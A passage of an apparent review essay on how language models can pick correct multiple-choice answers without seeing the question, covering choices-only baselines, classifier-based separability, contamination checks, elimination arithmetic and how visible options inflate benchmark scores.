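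On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so judging options singly doesn't explain their whole score. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with single options, perhaps because four long endings at once confused them. (Balepur and colleagues left Falcon out of this comparison because it did so poorly on single options.)

Finally, the models might have worked out what the missing question was. Each model wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as choosing directly, and on HellaSwag three of the four models did better. Replacing a model's own question with a random one from the test lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, so the models' questions helped. Balepur and colleagues read a sample of the questions Llama 2 wrote for ARC. Of the 43 that were answerable and had led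 to the right option, 42% meant the same as the original question.

ARC includes some reason-selection items, and one of them shows how a model can find the right option without the question, by using the possible explanations to infer what needs explaining. The options are that rubber is used as a transmitter, helps to ground "them", is a nonconductor, or is a conductor. From these, Falcon wrote a question about why people who work with electrical equipment wear rubber-soled shoes, and chose "nonconductor". The original question asked why electricians wear rubber boots and gloves.

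Stronger models often seem to find the right option without the question. For *BenchMarker* (2026), Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose an option without seeing the question, then guess the question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose correctly but guessed the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the models chose correctly on 83% of the items, but only 6% of the items counted as having shortcuts. The 6% may be too low, because many of TruthfulQA's answers repeat most of the question, so a model can guess the question correctly and still pick the answer by its style. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examines the strategies that models write out when they reason without the question.

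### Training a classifier on the options

Models score much higher when they are trained for this task. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to pick the right option without seeing the question. If a test had its own training items, they used those. Otherwise, they trained on half of the test and measured accuracy on the other half. The table shows their results, corrected for guessing.

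| Test | What it asks | Options | Accuracy without the question | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | Continue a passage (filtered HellaSwag) | 4 | 93% | 0.91 |
| HellaSwag | Continue a passage | 4 | 87% | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Avoid a common misconception | 2 | 83% | 0.66 |
| MMMU-Pro | Answer a question about an image | 10 | 51% | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer a harder exam question | 10 | 41% | 0.34 |
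| SuperGPQA | Answer a graduate-level question | 10 | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU | Answer an exam question | 4 | 39% | 0.19 |

Judged by accuracy alone, MMLU and MMLU-Pro look about equally flawed, but the corrected score is nearly twice as high for MMLU-Pro, which has more options. On MMMU-Pro, the classifier got half of the items right without seeing the question or the image.

None of these tests is mainly about reasons. The scores also measure how well a model can learn to pick the right option without the question, and a model without that training may do worse. Qwen3-4B got 41% on MMLU-Pro after Chandak and colleagues trained it to do this, but 23% when they only prompted it.

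### Why the true figure may be higher

The accuracy of the best possible rule for picking the right option from the options alone measures how separable the right options are from the wrong ones. No classifier can beat this rule, except by luck on a limited sample of items, but one can easily fall short of it by missing a pattern. A high score therefore proves that the options are separable, whereas a score near chance leaves open whether they are.

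For a test with two options in random order, we can write the relationship exactly. Let D be the total variation distance between the pairs in which the right option comes first and the pairs in which it comes second. This distance is 0 if the two kinds of pair are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. Then:

best possible accuracy = 1/2 + D/2

Rearranging this shows that D equals the chance-corrected score of the best possible rule. Qwen scored 0.66 on TruthfulQA v2, so D is at least about 0.66.

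Different classifiers miss different patterns. Chandak and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, an older and smaller model. It did about as well as Qwen on TruthfulQA v2, HellaSwag and MMLU, but stayed at chance on MMLU-Pro. Anyone who had tried only DeBERTa might have concluded that the options in MMLU-Pro contained no clues.

A prompted model can also succeed without the question where a trained model fails. Balepur and colleagues trained T5-Large on ARC's options alone, and it scored close to the majority baseline, while Llama 2 beat that baseline when prompted with a few examples. On HellaSwag, T5-Large did better, scoring 72.1% to Llama 2's 58.5%. The results probably differ because Llama 2 had more world knowledge, which helps with science questions, while T5-Large had far more examples from which to learn HellaSwag's style.

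### Why filtering doesn't fix it

Removing the items that a model can answer without the question may not solve the problem. GoldenSwag is a selection of HellaSwag items that other researchers made to reduce HellaSwag's flaws. Without the question, prompted models score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored higher, 93% against 87%.

A filter removes only the clues its makers can detect, so a trained classifier could plausibly find others, but that doesn't explain why the score went up. The score may have risen because fewer of GoldenSwag's items have more than one correct option. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues used language models to check both tests for flaws, and found this one in 18% of HellaSwag's items but only 4% of GoldenSwag's. If two endings are equally good, a classifier can only guess which one the key marks as correct, so removing such items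 should raise its score. The same check found mismatched grammar in 79% of GoldenSwag's items and 68% of HellaSwag's, and this difference might also have helped the classifier. No one seems to have tested either explanation.

Ovcharov's study of the Ukrainian exam tests filtering more directly. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, saw the options of each item in eight random orders without the question. Ovcharov discarded the items that it got right at least five times, along with a few that had too many unreadable replies. This left 8,128 of 11,990 items. Without the question, Haiku got only 20.4% of the remaining items right, which is below chance because the filter kept the items on which Haiku preferred a wrong option. GPT-5.6 got 51.5% of the same items right, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3%. Of the 18 models that took no part in the filtering, 14 scored within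 about three percentage points of what their preferences for certain letters would produce, so the filter would have seemed to work if only those 14 had been tested.

The exam and its answer key have been public since 2024, so the stronger models may have seen them in training. To check this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the models to fill it in. Gemini reproduced the option almost word for word on 8.6% of the items, but when it had to answer without seeing the question, it did no better on those items than on the others. This is some evidence against memorization, though Ovcharov had no equally strong model from before 2024 for comparison.

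### Where the clues come from

Right and wrong options are likely to differ in style whenever they come from different authors. In HellaSwag, people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Balepur and colleagues suggest this is why it had the highest choices-only scores of their three tests. In HaluEval, which tests whether models can spot invented answers, a rule based on length alone would do very well, because the invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, according to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026).

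MMLU-Pro also mixes options from different sources. GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong options for it, increasing the number of options per item from four to ten. This was meant to make guessing harder, and it did lower the models' ordinary scores. But Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues found that the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with distractors that were actually correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one item, the right answer is that an atomic number changes by "zero", and a model-written distractor is "does not change".

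A model may also recognize its own writing. Ovcharov had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new distractors for 113 exam items. Without seeing the question, Sonnet then got 38.1% of the items right, compared with 27.4% with the original distractors. There were too few items to be sure that the difference is real.

Human writers leave clues as well. The right option can stand out from the others, and Chandak and colleagues give two examples from MMLU-Pro. In a question about entropy, nine options have the unit "J/K" and the right one is just "0". In a question about cells, the right option lists many more cell parts than the others.

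Some clues come from a test's subject. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so the true answer is often a denial. On the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo and colleagues report that 25% of the true answers in TruthfulQA's two-option version start with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. They trained a simple classifier on six features of each answer, including its length, its number of negations and its amount of hedging. The classifier distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%, and removing the negation feature lowered this to 62.5%. It had no knowledge of the world, so its score can't come from knowing which answers are true. Qwen's 83% on the same test may come partly from such knowledge.

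On the Ukrainian exam, legal knowledge probably explains much of the success in finding the right option without the question. One item has the options "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the country's civil code can tell that only "minor" is legal language, and can guess that the question is about the rights of children. Simple clues helped little. Always choosing the option with the most words scores 30.1%. Searching for the options word for word in Ukrainian legislation scores only 12.8%, mostly because the search rarely singles out one option.

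### The odd one out in TruthfulQA

The two-option version of TruthfulQA was made to fix a serious flaw in the original multiple-choice version. The original listed several wrong answers with each right one, and many of the wrong answers were paraphrases of each other. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) showed that this made the right answer easy to find with two rules.

The first rule relies on only one option being right. If one option implies another, it must be wrong, because otherwise both would be right. In an item about whether water can be turned into wine, one option is that Jesus did it and another is that it can be done. The first implies the second, so the first can't be right. The other rule is to pick the odd one out. If five options each describe something terrible that will happen when you look at your reflection in a lake, and the sixth is that nothing will happen,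 the sixth is probably right.

Turner and Kurzeja combined these rules in a small decision tree, which applies both rules and guesses among the options left by whichever rule leaves fewer. They estimated from 256 items that the tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without the question, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. This estimate may be slightly too high, because they later found a mistake in how they had applied the first rule. When they had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the rules, the tree got 66.6%, or 0.57 after correction for guessing. For comparison, GPT-4 scored about 60% when given the questions at the time of its release.

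*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) explains the flaw. The answers were originally collected to help grade free-form responses, and included paraphrases to cover different ways of saying the same thing. The new version has one right and one wrong answer per question, so neither can be the odd one out, and the two are meant to match in format and length.

They doubted that models had exploited the old version much. If its extra options had helped, they argued, capable models should have done better on it, but nearly all models did better on the new version, which has two options. This is weak evidence, because a model that doesn't know the answer has a 50% chance of guessing it from two options and a much smaller chance from five or six. The classifiers' results on the new version show that matching the answers by hand left many other clues.

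### Would reasons give away more than answers?

Reason-selection tests may reveal the right option without the question more often than tests of answers do, but this is an inference, because no one appears to have compared the two directly. Reasons are usually whole sentences, which a model can judge without the question. Ovcharov ran GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions whose options, such as "i and iii", only refer to statements in the question. Without the question, both models got 22.8%, no better than chance. The comparison covers only two exams, but it is hard to see how a model could recognize "i and iii" as correct without the statements.

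A reason also tends to mention what it explains. A reader could guess most of the story from the right option in the nurse item. Longer options leave more room for differences in style, such as the extra uses of "not" and "no" that Wang and colleagues found in the correct reasons in their competition. The highest scores in the table above are for HellaSwag and GoldenSwag, which have long options, but those tests also have model-written distractors, so their scores don't show that length is the cause.

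On the other hand, although a false statement is usually a wrong answer, a true one can still be a bad reason. It's true that the hospital has to pay for its phone line, but that doesn't explain why the nurse should refuse. If all the options are true, a model can't find the right one just by knowing which statements are true. It also has to know or guess what needs explaining. Ovcharov tried something similar with legal answers, replacing the wrong options in 197 items with right answers to other questions. Sonnet's accuracy without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. But a score so far below chance means the options still contained a pattern, which a model could use if it learned to avoid whatever looked best to Sonnet.

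Even closely matched reasons can give away which one is right, as BERT showed by beating chance on the warrants alone.

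## Does success without the question make the full score worthless?

When BERT beat chance on the warrants alone, this was a sign that its full score was empty. It is tempting to conclude the same about every test with a high choices-only baseline. The argument goes like this:

1. A model can often find the right option without the question.
2. So it finds the right option in the same way when it can see the question.
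3. So its ordinary score doesn't measure the skill that the tester cares about.

Experiments such as those of Balepur and colleagues support the claim that models can succeed on many tests without seeing the question. It doesn't follow that models ignore the question when they have it, or that working from the options takes no understanding. A student who could guess half the answers from the options may still read the questions, and one who does work from the options may need to know the subject to succeed.

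A model that does well without the question may still need it for some items. *Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that InternLM-2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, scored 89% on HellaSwag with the question and 75% without it. The question must therefore have turned a wrong choice into a right one on at least 14% of the items. The two scores don't show whether the model also used the question on the other items.

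### Do models ignore what they can see?

Some of the best evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which the model must say whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Models often do well with the premise hidden, much as they do on multiple-choice tests with the question hidden.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained RoBERTa on a large dataset of this kind. It got 70% right from the second sentence alone and 91% from both. They picked items that looked easy to solve with shortcuts and edited the first sentence, the premise, so that the right answer changed. In one item, the second sentence describes a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a lush green field, which contradicts this, and the edited one puts her in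 the Sahara. A model that relied on the second sentence alone would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

RoBERTa got about 73% of 300 such items right, and about 75% of another 300 from a related task. It got only 42% right on edits that changed the answer from "neither" to "implies". Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that success with only part of the input is a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest, but doesn't prove that it is.

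Other models do ignore part of the input. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced premises with random ones from the same dataset. A model that had answered "implies" or "contradicts" should then have switched to "neither". Models trained on a small dataset called RTE changed their answers at least 97% of the time, but those trained on a much larger one, MNLI, did so only 47% to 82% of the time. The size of the available shortcut didn't by itself determine whether models ignored the rest of the input, because models trained on the reading test SQuAD 2.0 nearly always changed their answers even though part of the input revealed a lot about the answer.

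One of these experiments shows that a model can change how it answers without any change in its ordinary score. When Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs to the training data, the share of answers that the model T5-large changed on MNLI rose from 71.5% to 99.7%. Its ordinary accuracy was 89.3% both before and after.

### A contrast set of 820 questions

The multiple-choice counterpart of an edited premise is a contrast set, which consists of pairs of questions with the same options but different right answers. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built one from existing questions, starting with 7,611 from six tests of science and everyday knowledge, including ARC and CommonsenseQA.

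Two questions could form a pair if the right answer to each meant the same as a wrong option of the other. For example, one question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures (the sun) and has "rainfall" as a wrong option. Another asks what increases moisture (rain) and has "the sun" as a wrong option. In the contrast set, both questions have just two options, "the sun" and "rain". Many questions could pair with several others, so Balepur and Rudinger used an algorithm to find the largest possible number of pairs without using any question twice, which was 410. A model that ignores the question can't average more than 50% on them.

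They gave 12 open models, including versions of Llama 2, Mixtral and Gemma, the questions and options together, and ranked them by accuracy on the full collection and on the contrast set. To compare the rankings they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so if d of those pairs switch order between the rankings:

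τ = 1 − 2d/66

With five solved examples in the prompt, τ was 0.88, so about four pairs of models switched order. With ten, it was 0.91, or about three pairs. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the models was a "choices-only cheater".

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that no model relied on the options much *more than the others*. If all 12 had relied on them equally, all of their scores would have been less valid, but the ranking could have stayed the same. The models that did best with the question also tended to do best without it, so removing the shortcuts might have narrowed the gaps between models without changing their order. The drop in accuracy without the question would be more informative, but the original questions have up to eight options, so the two accuracies aren't directly comparable.

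The method also works only if the same answer appears in more than one question, which favors short answers. CommonsenseQA and QASC, where most options are a word or a short phrase, supplied 81% of the contrast set. PIQA, whose options describe how to do something, supplied 4 questions out of 1,838. Written reasons rarely repeat, so the same search through a test of reasons would probably find very few pairs.

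In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues found that ten newer models, including GPT-5, averaged 77% both on items with shortcuts and on items without them. Removing the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking of the models. If the models had relied heavily on shortcuts when they could see the question, we would expect them to do better on the items that had them, unless those items were harder in other ways.

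A model could still read the question and then exploit the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) measures this separately from success when the model sees only the options.

### What models write when the question is hidden

If a model works mainly from the options, its score may still be worth something, depending on how it uses them. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* investigates this use by examining the reasoning that models write before choosing. It tested 12 models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without the question, and with and without written reasoning.

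GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC when it saw only the options, or 0.41 after correction for guessing. Writing out reasoning improved accuracy in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test when the question was hidden, compared with at least 25 when it was visible. The results on SuperGPQA are the most worrying because, without written reasoning, GPT-5 Mini and two weaker models did only slightly better with the question than without it. When they reasoned first, the gap widened noticeably.

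One of the researchers read 180 pieces of reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model wrote about ARC items with hidden questions, and sorted the strategies into types. A second researcher independently labeled 20 of the pieces and agreed 93% of the time.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recall a fact | Living things need energy to survive, so that option must be true |
| Rule out false options | Spiders don't eat grass |
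| Notice a pattern | Three of the options are nonrenewable resources |
| Infer the question | The options suggest a question about getting reliable results |
| Use a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

Only the last of these clearly bypasses what ARC tests. In one item, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and Gemini correctly picked the engine because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. The question was about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini picked the bottle. Shallow cues like this were more common in failures than in successes on ARC, but no strategy predicted success or failure on MMLU.

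Inferring the question from the answer choices looks much more legitimate. Given the choices oil, coal, trees and aluminum, Gemini inferred that the question was probably which one is renewable, and chose trees. This requires some knowledge of natural resources. On ARC, the inferred question meant the same as the original 83% of the time when models chose the correct answer, and 9% of the time when they chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

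The contrast between 83% and 9% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that has chosen the wrong option will usually write a question to which that option is the answer, and such a question can hardly match the original. The 83% is better evidence, but a model could choose an option by some cue and then write a question to fit it. For example, a model that has already chosen "trees" could easily come up with a question about renewable resources.

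### Does the written reasoning show how the model chose?

The strategies are evidence about the models only if the written reasoning is connected to their choices. The researchers checked this in three ways. First, most models made the same choice with and without written reasoning far more often than chance would predict. Second, GPT-5 correctly identified a model's choice from the reasoning alone in more than 90% of cases. Third, the researchers altered the options in 42 ARC items, for example by duplicating the right answer or putting "banana" among statements about scientific research. The three models either changed their choice or mentioned the alteration every time.

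These checks would catch reasoning unconnected to the answer, but a plausible story made up afterward could pass the first two. A model can reach the same option by different routes, and a made-up justification still points to the chosen option. The third check comes closer to testing what influenced the choice, but a banana is much more conspicuous than the clues a trained classifier finds, such as slight differences in length or in the use of "not". A model could respond to those clues without mentioning them. GPT-5 also couldn't tell from the reasoning whether a choice was right, so the text may not contain whatever separates good guesses from bad ones.

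The researchers call the reasoning "soft evidence", which seems fair. It shows that models can describe a legitimate way to reach the right option. It is harder to tell how often they depend on that method, especially since writing out the reasoning often failed to improve their accuracy.

### Have the models seen the test?

Models might also succeed without the question because they remember the item from training. Cao and colleagues argue that this contamination is the main cause. They tested 17 open models on six tests and found that shuffling the options barely changed accuracy, with the average on ARC going from 38.4% to 38.2%. Replacing the wrong options with ones from other items lowered accuracy much more, with Qwen2-72B, for example, falling from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU. Cao and colleagues suspect that models remember particular combinations of options. But new wrong options also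 make the question harder to infer, so the drop fits either explanation.

The researchers got better evidence by deliberately contaminating a model. They trained Llama 2 7B on MMLU items from 15 subjects and kept 15 other subjects for comparison. Its accuracy without the question rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on the subjects it had trained on, but only from 27.7% to 36.5% on the others. If the model had mainly learned how people write MMLU's options, the two groups should have improved about equally. So contamination can clearly produce high choices-only scores, but the experiment didn't measure how contaminated the models that companies release are.

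Cao and colleagues also propose a way to detect it. Their detector shuffles an item's options four times and flags the item if the model picks the right one at least twice without the question. To test it, they trained Llama 2 on 5,000 HellaSwag items and used 5,000 MMLU items as the clean set. The detector caught 85% of the HellaSwag items, and 76% of the items it flagged were from HellaSwag. These figures imply that it also flagged about 26% of the clean items, which is what blind guessing would produce:

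1 − 0.75⁴ − 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.26

A bigger problem is that all the contaminated items came from one test and all the clean items from another. Llama 2 may have learned HellaSwag's style, as classifiers can, without memorizing any particular item. HellaSwag items absent from its training data would have made a fairer clean set.

The detector is more useful for showing that the question matters. Cao and colleagues removed every item that it flagged for any of their models. On the remaining items, each model had picked the right option at most once in four tries without the question. With the question, Qwen2-72B scored 92.6% on the remaining ARC items, just 3 points below its score on the full test. On HellaSwag it fell by 31 points, to 59.5%. We should expect some drop, because the filter removes items that models tend to get right. But 59.5% is still far more than Qwen2-72B could have scored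 on those items from the options alone.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) found little sign of memorization in their study of medical exams, *From Small to Large*. They asked 12 models to reconstruct 2,576 questions from their options. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, succeeded on 27%. Two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 successful reconstructions from across the models and judged that the options and textbook knowledge were enough to explain 107 of them. Neither run found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This is a weak check, because the models had been instructed not to invent details about patients. In a stronger check, models tried to complete a question from its first half. Telling them which test it came from brought their versions no closer to the original wording on average. The models could still have learned from the questions in training without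 memorizing the words.

When shown both the question and the options, the 12 models averaged 88% on questions they could reconstruct and 81% on those they couldn't. So remembering or inferring the questions can't explain most of their success. But a model can notice that one option is longer than the others without reconstructing the question, so artifacts like this may explain part of even the 81%.

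### Inferring a passage is not reading it

Whether inferring the question counts as cheating depends on the test. ARC tests knowledge of science, and a model that infers a science question and answers it is using that knowledge. A reading test is meant to show whether someone can get information from a passage. *No Question, No Passage, No Problem* describes an experiment with five such tests in which models beat the majority baseline without seeing the passage or the question.

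The researchers had models try two strategies, either ruling out options one at a time or imagining a passage that would make an option right. Both were about as accurate as choosing directly, which the researchers take as a sign of genuine reasoning. But similar accuracy doesn't show that the models normally use either strategy. Even if they do, imagining a passage is a different skill from reading one, so points earned by imagining a passage are almost no evidence of how well a model reads.

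### A low choices-only score doesn't clear a test

The opposite mistake is to assume that a test is sound because models fail without the question. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show why with an artificial dataset for natural language inference. They add one code word to the premise and another to the second sentence. The two words together give away the answer:

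| Code word in premise | B in second sentence | D in second sentence | F in second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | implies | neither | contradicts |
| C | contradicts | implies | neither |
| E | neither | contradicts | implies |

Each code word appears once with every answer, so a model given only one of the sentences can't use its code word to find the answer. If it is given both, it can get every item right from the two code words without understanding either sentence.

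Real datasets contain weaker versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on the second sentence alone, and it got 70.1% right. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so with one extra word BERT solved 15% of the items that had seemed to require the whole premise. In one item, the noun was "camera" and the second sentence said that a young boy is crying. BERT now correctly answered that the premise contradicts the second sentence. People in the training data tend to smile at cameras, but few readers would say that "camera" contradicts "crying".

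Contrast sets have the same weakness. Balepur and Rudinger's pairs force a model to use the question, but a model can match "moisture" with "rain" without knowing anything about the weather. After training on opposite claims, BERT used word associations like this to beat chance on the warrant test.

### When the options are reasons

On a test of reasons, working out the hidden question may take some understanding. In the nurse item, option A is that the man has not agreed to let the caller know he is in the hospital. A model could conclude from this that a nurse shouldn't tell the caller, and then infer that the question is why a nurse refused. Drawing that conclusion is the third ability on Hills's list, so the model would be using the link between reason and conclusion that the item tests.

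The model could also infer the question from word associations. "Hospital" and "private" suggest confidentiality, and questions about confidentiality usually ask why someone kept quiet. The same doubt applies to the ARC item about electricians, where Falcon inferred a question about rubber-soled shoes. It may have used the fact that rubber protects people by blocking current, or only that texts about electrical work often mention rubber. A grader who checks whether the inferred question matches the original will give full credit either way.

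The distractors also affect what a choices-only score shows. In the nurse item, the three distractors together suggest that somebody didn't want to talk on the phone. A model that infers this must still choose the best reason, which may require understanding something about privacy. If the distractors explained unrelated events, each would suggest a different question, and the model would have no good way to tell which one the tester had asked. A high choices-only score on such a test would be stronger evidence of an artifact.

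Nobody seems to have sorted models' strategies on reason-selection items as the researchers did for ARC. To separate understanding from knowledge of the topic, one could show a model a single reason and ask what it explains, then reverse the reason without changing the subject. If the man *has* agreed to let the caller know, the words still suggest hospitals and privacy, but the reason now supports telling the caller. A model that understands the reason should infer a question about why the nurse answered, while one that knows only the topic will probably still infer a question about why the nurse refused.

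## How much do visible options help a model that sees the question?

On an ordinary test, a model sees the question and the options together and can check each option against the question. This can raise its score even if the options contain no artifacts that would let it beat chance with the question hidden. To measure the effect, researchers compare a model's multiple-choice score with its score on the same questions without options, or they remove the correct option and test whether the model detects that it is missing.

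### Reaching the right option without the reason

Suppose a model must choose the reason a nurse was right not to tell a caller whether a man is a patient, and the four options are the man's privacy, how busy the nurse was, the hospital's phone bill and the time of the call. A model that can't identify the reason may still rule out the phone bill as irrelevant, and the time because the same problem would arise at any hour. A guess between the remaining two options is right half the time.

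A model can also work backwards by supposing that each option is true and checking whether the nurse should then refuse. If nurses are too busy to chat, this one could still take a second to say yes or no. If the man's stay is private and he hasn't agreed to share it, the nurse should say nothing. On a math test, a model can work backwards by plugging each listed number into an equation it can't solve. Working backwards from reasons takes some understanding, as inferring a hidden question can, but the model doesn't have to come up with privacy on its own.

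The model may instead come up with its own reason and pick the option closest to it. Suppose it decides that hospital staff may not give out any information by phone. That's wrong, since nobody would mind if the nurse told callers the visiting hours. But only option A is about telling the caller something, so the model picks it and gets full credit despite its mistaken reason.

### How elimination inflates a score

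Suppose a model grasps the reason in 40% of four-option items. In the rest, it can strike out two absurd options and has to guess between the other two. Its expected accuracy is:

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70

The chance-corrected score is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. This is still well above 0.40 because the model guesses between two options, while the correction is for guessing among four.

More generally, if the model can narrow the other items down to *m* options, including the right one, it guesses among *m* instead of all *k*. With *s* as the share of items in which it grasps the reason:

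accuracy = s + (1 − s)/m

chance-corrected score = s + (1 − s) × (k − m) / (m(k − 1))

Everything after the *s* in the second formula is error. For the model above, it depends on the distractors like this:

| Distractors struck out | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Adding more absurd distractors increases the error. If the item has ten options and the model can rule out eight, its accuracy is still 70%, but its corrected score rises to 0.67 because the correction is now based on a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly.

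Real distractors vary in quality. If the model can rule out each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, then its average accuracy on the items where it lacks the reason is:

(1 + p + p² + … + p^(k−1)) / k

With four options and *s* still at 0.40, the corrected score is 0.42 when *p* is 0.1, about 0.58 when *p* is 0.5, and 0.89 when *p* is 0.9. The tester sees only the score and usually doesn't know *p*. An accuracy of 70% on four options could come from a model that grasps 60% of the reasons and can't eliminate any distractors, one that grasps 55% and can always eliminate one, or one that grasps 40% and can always eliminate two.

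Testers can measure elimination directly by asking a model to list the wrong options. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried this on 31 models. A model earned credit for each wrong option it listed but scored zero for the item if it listed the right answer. This scoring ranked the models differently from plain accuracy, and the difference was larger than the one caused by rewording the usual prompt. Some models, such as Llama 3.1, tended not to rule out any options.

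Older models were also bad at elimination when told to use it. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, found that GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Falcon always did worse when they reasoned toward the wrong options than when they reasoned toward the right one. This fits RULE's finding that models struggle to say why wrong options are wrong. But a model's score rises as long as it is less likely to pick bad options than good ones, even if it doesn't explicitly eliminate the bad ones or explain what is wrong with them.

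### The same questions with and without options

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Narun Raman, Taylor Lundy and Kevin Leyton-Brown measured how much options help 27 models on 15 tests, mostly of knowledge and mathematics. They presented the questions in five ways:

1. The model sees only the options.
2. It sees the question and the options, reasons in writing and then chooses.
3. It sees only the question, reasons and answers freely.
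4. It reasons and answers freely, and only then sees the options and chooses.
5. It chooses from a list in which "No other option is correct" has replaced one of the options.

Comparing the second format with the third shows how much the options help. Every model with more than about 50 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher with options. The gap was larger for reasoning models, which always write out their reasoning before answering. OpenAI's o3 must be an exception, since it got 77% right without options and could gain at most 23 points.

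Some of this gap is ordinary guessing, which a free-form question doesn't reward. To allow for that, Raman and colleagues calculated what they call exploitation. If A_options is a model's accuracy with *k* options and A_free its accuracy without them, their formula amounts to:

exploitation = A_options − [A_free + (1 − A_free)/k]

The part in brackets is the score the model would get if it guessed blindly whenever it couldn't answer without options. If the model in the earlier example can answer without options only when it grasps the reason, its exploitation is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. Dividing this by 1 − 1/k gives the error of 0.20 in the table. Nearly every model in the study scored higher with options than blind guessing could explain.

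The measured gap may be too large, however, because a program graded the free answers by comparing numbers and formulas with the key, and no model checked whether two answers meant the same thing. If the key was in words, the program could have marked a correct paraphrase wrong, even though the model that wrote it would easily have picked the matching option.

Picking the option closest to a model's own answer explains only part of the gap. When a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, the right option was the closest to its wrong answer about 23% of the time. For two of Google's smaller Gemma models, which aren't reasoning models, the figure was over 80%. The other cases presumably involve elimination, working backwards or clues in the options, but the study includes no count of each.

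### Reasoning before the options appear

Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a good proxy for how well models answer freely, provided the models do all their reasoning before they see the options. In the fourth format, a model that has finished reasoning must reply with a single letter. It can still pick the option closest to its answer, but it can't test the options one by one in writing.

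They compared this with the second format, in which the model reasons with the options in view. In the first format, some models reached the right answer without seeing the options and then picked the wrong letter, so an item counted as correct if the model succeeded at either step. Even with this allowance, and after subtracting what each model could score from the options alone, all but one of the models did better when they could reason about the options.

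This evidence comes from models that can answer without reasoning. Most reasoning models can't reply with just a letter, and start reasoning again once the options appear. The exceptions in the study were the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning the researchers could switch off for the second step. These models gained more from reasoning about the options than any non-reasoning model did. So the conclusion is least certain for reasoning models, which options seem to help most.

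In theory, better distractors should also narrow the gap, because a model can rule out fewer of them. Raman and colleagues tested harder distractors by comparing MMLU with MMLU-Pro, but only with the question hidden. MMLU-Pro was usually harder for models to exploit, but reasoning models still gained more from its options than other models gained from MMLU's.

### Taking the right option away

A model that can work out the answer should recognize when it isn't listed. In the nurse item, a tester could replace option A, the privacy answer, with "None of these is the reason". A model that understands the reason for the refusal should then choose the new option, while one that picks the nearest answer will choose the one about nurses being busy.

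Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) suspected that models often pick the option that seems least wrong (*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*). They took questions that a model had answered correctly in every order of the options and replaced the right answer with "None of the above". GPT-4o chose that option only 60% to 69% of the time. When the same model judged the original wrong options one at a time, it accepted 20% to 30% of them as correct.

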